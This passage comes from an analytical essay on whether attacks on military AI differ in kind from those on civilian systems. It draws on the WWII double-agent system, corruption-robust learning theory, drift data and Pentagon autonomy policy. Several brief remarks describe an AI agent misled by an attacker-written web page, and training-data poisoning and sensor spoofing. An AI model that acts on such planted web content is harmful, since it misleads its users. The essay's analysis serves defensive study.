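Once half the inputs are hostile, then, a learner may be unable to identify a single answer without outside help. Past that point, a defender needs a trusted source to recover, though a small one is often enough. For a military system that combines reports, having such a source may matter more than whether the hostile share is 45% or 55%.

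### A spy network under enemy control

Germany's spy network in Britain during the Second World War had a hostile share close to 100%. Andrew writes in *MI5 in World War II* that MI5, the British security service, turned 120 German agents into double agents. The historian J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that coordinated their reports, claimed in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) that for most of the war, Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

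Many of the reports contained true information, because agents who sent only falsehoods would soon have lost the Germans' trust. But the British crafted the true reports too, choosing them to influence what the Germans believed. A count of false statements would have given a much lower share than a count of crafted reports.

Comparing the agents' reports with each other could not have revealed the deception. The Catalan agent Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, convinced the Germans that he had a network of 28 sub-agents, whom he and his MI5 case officer had invented. If German analysts had counted Garbo and his network as 29 sources, the median of the reports would have been whatever the British wanted. List-decodable learning wouldn't have helped either, because there was no honest group of reports to find.

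Garbo helped persuade the Germans that the main Allied landing in 1944 would be near Calais, not in Normandy. Four weeks after the Normandy landings, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had held back or recalled divisions because they still feared an attack at Calais. The Germans awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

Only an independent source could have exposed the agents, and Germany had one for part of their work. It had fitted some of its V-1 flying bombs with radio transmitters, whose signals showed that the bombs were landing short of their targets in London. The Germans believed the agents' contrary reports instead, which shows that an independent source does not help a defender who trusts the corrupted one more.

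Britain could check whether the deception was working because it intercepted and decoded German messages. The British therefore knew that the hostile share was close to 100%, while the Germans could not calculate it from the reports.

Germany accepted crafted reports as honest, and Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake. According to Andrew, Anthony Blunt and the other Cambridge spies sent Moscow so much genuine material that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943, Moscow decided that the spies must be part of a British deception, and it accepted them as genuine only a few months before the Normandy landings.

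Masterman was describing his own work in a report he wrote for MI5 in 1945. But according to the book's foreword, the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war and found no reason to doubt the British account.

Civilian systems can be in Germany's position on a small scale, as when an AI agent answers a question using only a web page that an attacker wrote.

### Losses that grow with the corruption

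In other problems, the right method avoids a threshold that a simpler method would have. Suppose an air-defence unit repeatedly chooses between two types of interceptor and learns only whether the one it chose hit the target. Type A hits 80% of the time and type B 60%, but the unit doesn't know these rates. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem. They measure regret, which here is the number of hits lost by not always using A.

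A common method tries both types for a while and then drops the one that looks worse. If an opponent falsifies A's first 50 results, the unit may drop A for good. It would then lose about 2,000 hits over the next 10,000 launches, even though the opponent had stopped interfering. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) describes how standard methods can discard the best option after a small amount of corruption.

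*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris et al., 2018) presents methods that avoid this. Let C be the total amount by which the opponent changes the results, so turning 50 hits into misses gives a C of 50. With these methods, the extra regret grows roughly in proportion to C, and losses no longer continue indefinitely after a short attack. The 2019 paper improved the guarantee with a method that doesn't require knowing C in advance. One way to get this protection is to keep testing an option that looks bad, though less often, so that later uncorrupted results can correct the mistake.

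If the opponent falsifies a share s of T results, each counted as 0 or 1, C is at most sT. The extra loss per decision is then roughly proportional to s, so a hostile share ten times as large causes about ten times the extra loss. This is a difference of degree, at least until the losses are so large that the method is no better than choosing at random.

Other methods assume an opponent controls every result, but their guarantees are much weaker when most results are honest. Their regret typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions instead of its logarithm. For a million decisions, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. The newer methods provide guarantees that change gradually between these extremes.

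Researchers have since extended the approach to many related problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions in which the learner compares options in pairs or several learners cooperate, and adds a version for ranked lists such as search results. These systems all learn while in use, so falsified results affect both their training and their next decision.

### When every label is true

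An opponent who chooses the inputs can keep causing errors indefinitely, even if every label is correct. Suppose an alarm has to learn the cut-off between 0 and 1 above which a signal is dangerous. It classifies each signal and then receives the correct label.

If the signals are random, the alarm can easily learn the cut-off by estimating it as halfway between the strongest safe signal and the weakest dangerous one so far. After n signals, its chance of error on the next is about 1/(2n), so it makes only about seven mistakes in its first million signals.

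Suppose an opponent chooses the signals and can predict the alarm's guesses. It sends 0.5. If the alarm guesses "safe", the right answer is "dangerous", so the cut-off is below 0.5 and the opponent sends 0.25 next. If the alarm then guesses "dangerous", the right answer is "safe", and the next signal is 0.375. Each signal halves the range where the cut-off could be, and the alarm is wrong every time. No label is false, because some cut-off fits all the answers, and the opponent could have worked out which one before sending the first signal. An alarm that guesses at random is still wrong half the time on average.

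*Online Learning* (2011) describes two relevant measures of difficulty. When examples are random, the measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off classifies a weak signal as dangerous and a stronger one as safe. When an opponent chooses the inputs, the measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of errors the opponent can force, which is infinite for cut-offs.

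This is the clearest change in what is possible, and it comes from the opponent's control over the signals. An opponent who chose only 1% of a million signals could still force an error on each of those 10,000, compared with about seven errors for random signals. The hostile share affects how often errors occur, but not whether they eventually stop.

### Limited precision

The opponent needs extraordinary precision to keep this up. After 20 signals, the remaining range is less than a millionth of the original. An opponent who could set a signal only to the nearest thousandth would run out of useful values after about ten errors. Forcing a million errors would require setting signals to about 300,000 decimal places.

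Smoothed analysis studies an opponent who can choose roughly, but not exactly, where an input falls. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) measures the opponent's precision by a number σ. The opponent can make an input at most 1/σ times as likely to fall in any given region as it would be if inputs were uniformly random. At σ = 1 the opponent has no choice, and at σ = 0.01 it can concentrate its inputs on 1% of the range.

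Suppose σ is 0.01 and the alarm has narrowed the cut-off to a gap one ten-thousandth as wide as the full range. Even if the opponent aims at that gap, each signal has at most a 1% chance of landing in it. Signals outside the gap can't cause errors, so errors become rarer as the gap shrinks.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) extended this reasoning to opponents who react to all earlier inputs and decisions. An important step is to show that each of the opponent's inputs behaves like one picked from a batch of uniformly random inputs, with a batch size of about 1/σ times a logarithmic factor. The learner's task is then not much harder than learning from a larger random sample, which is easy for cut-offs.

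*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) notes an earlier result that regret for cut-offs grows no faster than the square root of the number of inputs when the opponent is smoothed. Over a million signals, this means on the order of 1,000 errors, or 0.1%, and the rate keeps falling as more signals arrive.

Learning is therefore impossible only against an opponent with perfect precision. Any limit on precision makes learning possible again, although the number of errors can rise as the limit loosens. Because any real opponent has limited precision, its inputs differ from random ones only in degree.

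Physical opponents are some way from that endpoint, because wind moves a decoy and distance blurs the pattern on a vehicle. An attacker using digital inputs can be much more exact. A fraudster can choose a payment to the cent, but the 100,000 possible amounts between €0 and €1,000 are only enough to force about 17 errors against a single cut-off by repeated halving. Filters with many features give an attacker more inputs to choose from. The attacker also has to see or predict the system's answers, which is usually easier for a spammer than for an army.

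## The settings compared, and whether the measures settle the question

The table below gives one figure per measure for each setting. Drift is the total variation distance between two periods. Nobody has measured it for card payments or web pages, so those cells give the largest drift opponents could cause by replacing everything they send. In the last column, "good" means mandatory reports from a whole industry, "fair" means one party's count with known gaps, and "poor" means an estimate.

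| Setting | Hostile share | Drift | Scene control | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments in the EEA | 0.015% of payments made | At most 0.00015 | Step 1 | Good |
| Email sent to RWTH Aachen | 80.2% of attempted messages | 0.33 in a year | Step 1 | Fair |
| Company log-ins | 19% of attempts | No figure | Step 1 | Fair |
| Web pages open to AI agents | 0.0008% of pages | At most 0.000008 | Step 1 | Fair |
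| Airliners' satellite navigation | 0.85% of flights | 0.20 in 11 months | Step 2 | Poor |
| Road signs | No count | No figure | Step 2 | None |
| Drones launched at Ukraine | 40% of drones | 0.31 in four months | Step 3 | Fair |
| Military vehicles filmed from the air | No count | No figure | Step 3 | None |

The last two rows are military and the rest are civilian, although the false signals that reach airliners usually come from armies. The two figures for airliners aren't fully comparable, because the share covers mostly spoofing worldwide and the drift covers all interference around the Baltic.

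The settings rank differently depending on the measure. Email has the largest hostile share but ties with card payments for the least scene control, even though the hostile share in card payments is over 5,000 times smaller. Road signs rank above email on scene control, though probably hardly any of their inputs are crafted. Drift follows hostile share more closely, because opponents who send few inputs can't change the inputs as a whole much. Still, the order of the top two depends on whether one counts total or monthly drift, since email changed slightly more in total but the drones changed almost three times as fast per month.

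### Looking for a cut-off

No cut-off on hostile share separates the drone attacks from every civilian setting. The hostile share is 40% for the drone attacks and 80% for Aachen's email, so any cut-off low enough to include the drone attacks also includes the email.

Drift per month seems more promising, but whether the drones drift faster than email depends on the periods compared. They drift much faster over the periods in the table. Between June and September 2024, however, Aachen's hostile share fell from 80.5% to 47.5%, a distance of at least 0.33 in three months, or 0.11 a month, compared with 0.08 for the drones.

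This comparison is still unequal, because the email figure includes honest messages and the drone figure covers only what the attacker sent. Bank transfers allow a fairer comparison, because the figures cover only fraudulent transfers. Manipulation of the payer rose from 65% to 74% of their value in a year, a distance of 0.09. On that basis, Russia changed its drones about ten times as fast as the fraudsters changed their methods. This is the best sign in these figures that a military opponent adapts faster, but it compares only two opponents and sorts each one's inputs into only two categories. Finer categories could raise either number.

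On scene control, a cut-off between steps two and three does separate the military rows from the others. This is partly built into the scale, because its example of step three is an army that decides where its vehicles go. The steps also describe the usual case in each setting, and individual systems can be at other steps. A spoofer is at step four against any drone that can navigate only by the spoofed signal, whether it carries parcels or explosives. Someone who writes a web page is also at step four when an AI agent reads nothing else for its task. Spammers who send mail to an army's server are at step one.

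Combining the measures into one test doesn't settle the question, because anyone can build a test that only one chosen setting passes, unless another setting equals or beats it on every measure. For example, if a test requires a hostile share of at least 10%, drift of at least 0.1 and scene control of at least step three, the drone attacks pass and no civilian row does. With figures for only one military setting, finding a test that separated it from the civilian ones was close to guaranteed.

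The test also gives wrong results outside the table. If the air defences had 10,000 other radar tracks to sort on the night of 5–6 December, decoys made up 3.3% of all tracks, and the drone attack fails the test. A parcel drone that navigates only by satellite would pass while in range of a spoofer, because nearly all its signals would be false, they would have changed completely within minutes, and nothing on board could check them.

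### What a measure would need

To show a difference in kind and not just degree, a measure must count hostile inputs in the same unit in military and civilian settings, because otherwise the difference may come from how people count. There must also be a gap or threshold between the two settings, since any other line through a continuous range is arbitrary. Finally, something must change at that point, such as a defence that stops working, because otherwise the line doesn't mark a difference in kind.

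| Measure | Common unit | Gap or threshold between military and civilian | Something changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile share | No | No | Only in systems that combine inputs |
| Drift | Partly | No | Only if labels arrive too late |
| Scene control | No | Partly | Yes, but at step four |

Hostile shares from different settings aren't directly comparable, because a fraction of payments and a fraction of flights measure different things. Counting the items each system judges would fix this in principle, but the public figures for Ukraine count drones launched, while a classifier would judge radar tracks. The median of a group of sensors fails once opponents control half of them. By that threshold, the university's email would be hopeless to filter and the drone attacks, at 40%, would be manageable. But the threshold doesn't apply to the email, because a mail filter judges each message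 separately.

Total variation distance measures drift in a common unit, but only if the categories and periods match, which they rarely do. Drift has a natural threshold, where a change is complete before the first labels arrive. Past that threshold, a defender who retrains on labelled examples is always preparing for the previous trick. But the threshold depends on the delay as well as the drift, and both civilian and military defenders can be past it. For example, a bank that waits 120 days for labels is too late for any trick that fraudsters adopt within four months, and an army that needs six months to retrain a model can't keep up when tyres appear on bombers overnight.

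Scene control has no unit, only ranks. It comes closest to meeting the other conditions, because the table has a gap and losing the last trusted channel changes what a defender can do. But the gap falls between steps two and three, where nothing in particular becomes impossible, while the change comes at step four, which no row of the table reaches.

### Consequences, institutions and intent

Writers on military AI mostly argue from other grounds. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that AI does not give armed forces vulnerabilities that are "fundamentally new in kind compared to existing cyber risks". Enemies can steal a model, poison its training data, spoof its sensors, cut its data links or damage its hardware. In her view, the consequences differ because once NATO relies on AI to support its decisions, interference could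 affect its ability to see, decide and act under pressure.

Her report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on documents, interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios, so it offers expert judgement and no measurements. She compares military AI with existing cyber risks rather than with civilian AI, so her conclusion is compatible with a large difference between armies and banks if military networks were already unlike civilian ones. She also expects foreign interference to become hard to tell from ordinary failure as military systems become more complex, and a defender who can't tell them apart can't count the hostile inputs to measure their share.

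*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) takes the opposite side on the general question. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, the US military academy, is responding to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, because of caution, regulation and cost. They make an exception for military AI, and Sullivan gives three reasons to support that exception.

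The first reason is that rivalry gives armies an incentive to adopt AI early, and the Pentagon's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The second is that other people bear much of the burden of failure, since taxpayers fund the projects that don't work and soldiers and civilians suffer from the errors. The third is secrecy, which prevents outsiders from checking results. Even insiders may not know what happened, because battlefield facts are hard to establish. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

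None of this depends on what an opponent feeds into the system. A logistics program that received no hostile inputs would still be "abnormal" if an army bought it in a hurry and kept its errors secret. So Sullivan could be right even if all three measures showed only a difference of degree. But he argues that military institutions weaken, or in some cases invert, the feedback that restrains civilian technology, and weaker feedback is also a matter of degree. His Ukrainian example complicates this argument, because a government-backed programme there lets foreign firms test weapons in combat and gives them performance data in real time, much faster than a bank learns about fraud.

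In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, the US Army researchers Kott and Stump (2019) rank the adversarial nature of the battlefield above all other concerns, because machines there face accidents and also an opponent who plans to deceive and destroy them. This intent distinguishes a battlefield from an earthquake zone but not from a bank, whose opponents also plan.

Kott and Stump's stronger point concerns learning. Civilian image classifiers improved dramatically thanks to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs with one main object in each. On a battlefield, they expect few examples, hardly any useful labels, half-hidden objects and some samples that the enemy planted. A system would have to learn from this data while both sides keep changing their tactics.

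Their picture also suggests that the hostile share could be low in a very dangerous place. They think a future city battlefield might contain millions of connected devices per square kilometre, most of them belonging to civilians. If an enemy had tampered with 1,000 out of a million, the hostile share by device would be 0.1%, far below the share for company log-ins. They also don't assume that the enemy controls everything. Their remedy is to check what a model has learned against other models and other kinds of data, which requires at least one channel that the enemy hasn't corrupted.

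### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires enough testing to give confidence that an autonomous weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For weapons with AI, tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new input data. An autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval must be reviewed again if the expected countermeasures change beyond what those officials approved.

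These rules deal with drift and scene control in practical terms, but they set no figure for either, or for the hostile share. The directive defines "failure" to include decoys, spoofing and jamming along with coding errors and operators' mistakes. A successful decoy is therefore the same type of event as a software bug, which fits the view that the difference is one of degree. The definition also allows for a trade-off, since reducing failures to an acceptable level doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

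The directive covers weapons, not all military systems. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the 2023 text, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the government had still not published a new version in late September, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (2026). The 2023 version was therefore apparently still in force then.

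谭, citing the *Washington Post*, adds that American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several clauses from a UN text, including one that AI weapons should behave predictably and reliably. Some of those clauses resembled parts of the directive. Their objections may hint at what the Pentagon will drop from the directive, but a negotiating position is weak evidence about a domestic rule. Outsiders would also struggle to see the effect, because the department has said little about which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop.

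### The case for a difference in kind

The most persuasive argument that military AI faces a different kind of adversary is that each measure, when high, removes the remedy for another. A defender who receives mostly crafted inputs can often recover with a few trusted examples, but a defender with no trusted channel can't get any. If the opponent also changes quickly, examples from last month no longer help.

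Suppose a navy has narrowed a ship's position down to five candidates and needs one sighting from a patrol aircraft to pick the right one. If the enemy can fake the aircraft's report too, the navy still can't tell which of the five is right. If the report is genuine but the ship has moved by the time the report arrives, the navy has to start again. A high score on all three measures could therefore leave the navy with no working defence, while every civilian system in the table keeps at least one. The mail server can check a sender's reputation, and the bank has a payment history that the thief didn't create.

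Few military systems are in such a bad position, however. Ukraine's crews have several ways to check a radar track. The German spy network in Britain came closer, but Germany still had the V-1s' radio transmitters as an independent source. Some civilian systems are in that position, such as the AI agent that reads only an attacker's page.

The argument also proves less than it seems to. Losing the last trusted channel is a threshold difference, not a radical difference in kind. It separates systems that have a trusted channel from systems that don't, and armies and companies both own systems of each type.

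### The case for a difference in degree

Those who think the difference is one of degree can point out that small changes turn a civilian case into a military one on the three measures. An airliner passing Kaliningrad would be as easy to mislead as a cheap attack drone if it lost the use of ground beacons, its inertial sensors, its barometer and its radio contact with controllers, yet its owner would be the same. The email figures also support this view. Aachen's mail had a larger hostile share than the drone attacks, and it changed faster per month between June and September 2024, though it changed more slowly over the longer period in the table.

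One could reply that small steps can still cross a threshold, or that the steps show continuity only in the properties that someone has measured. Adler allowed for things that differ in degree in many respects and in kind in one more, so perhaps only military opponents have some fourth property. An obvious candidate is the ability to destroy the sensor instead of misleading it, and Kott and Stump list physical destruction as the first threat. But this too looks like a difference of degree, because vandals smash cameras and thieves cut cables.

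A better objection is that the evidence is weak. Only one military setting, a defence against drones, has figures for all three measures, and those are figures Ukraine chooses to publish. Armies have good reasons to hide how often an enemy deceives them. A classified system might score higher than every civilian one on all three measures, and nobody outside would know. The figures show that some military systems overlap with civilian ones, so not all military systems are different, but they can't rule out that some are.

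### What the three measures leave out

Even perfect figures would not tell a defender how much to worry, because all three measures ignore the harm that each error does. Let n be the number of inputs per day, s the hostile share, m the fraction of crafted inputs that succeed and L the loss from each success. The expected daily loss is

n × s × m × L.

The table compares a mail filter with an air-defence classifier, using invented figures.

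| | Mail filter | Air-defence classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile share | 80% | 0.1% |
| Crafted inputs | 800,000 | 10 |
| Fraction that succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 8,000 | 1 |
| Loss per success | $0.05 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected daily loss | $400 | $1,000,000 |

The classifier's hostile share is 800 times smaller, but its expected loss is 2,500 times larger. The exact cost of an air-defence error hardly affects which expected loss is higher, because the classifier's is higher whenever an error costs more than $400.

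This is the difference in consequences that Kunertova describes, but it isn't unique to armies. Harm per error can also vary enormously within a single inbox. The median business email scam that Cloudflare's analysts identified sought $48,950, about as much as 980,000 spam messages would cost at five cents each.

Targeting raises the harm further, as when an army with little paint uses it only on its missile launchers. The most damaging error may also be one whose consequences are political. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the Pentagon that an incident involving an autonomous weapon could cause American forces to lose access to foreign bases or airspace. He argued that this makes adversaries more likely to trigger incidents deliberately by manipulating systems the military fielded in haste. A single crafted input might be enough to cause such an incident.

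Slow feedback multiplies the loss from any trick that works. If a trick costs $10,000 a day, a defender who takes one day to notice and fix it loses $10,000, and one who takes 120 days loses $1.2 million. The hostile share could be the same for both. Drift could be lower for the slower defender, because an opponent has no reason to change a trick that still works.

Finally, the measures don't show whether errors happen together. Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles, each with a camera system that has a 1% chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, about ten vehicles fail, and practically never more than 30. If every vehicle runs the same model, and any pattern that fools one fools them all, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten either way, but the army can replace ten vehicles much more easily than 1,000. Self-driving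 cars from one manufacturer have the same weakness if they run the same software.
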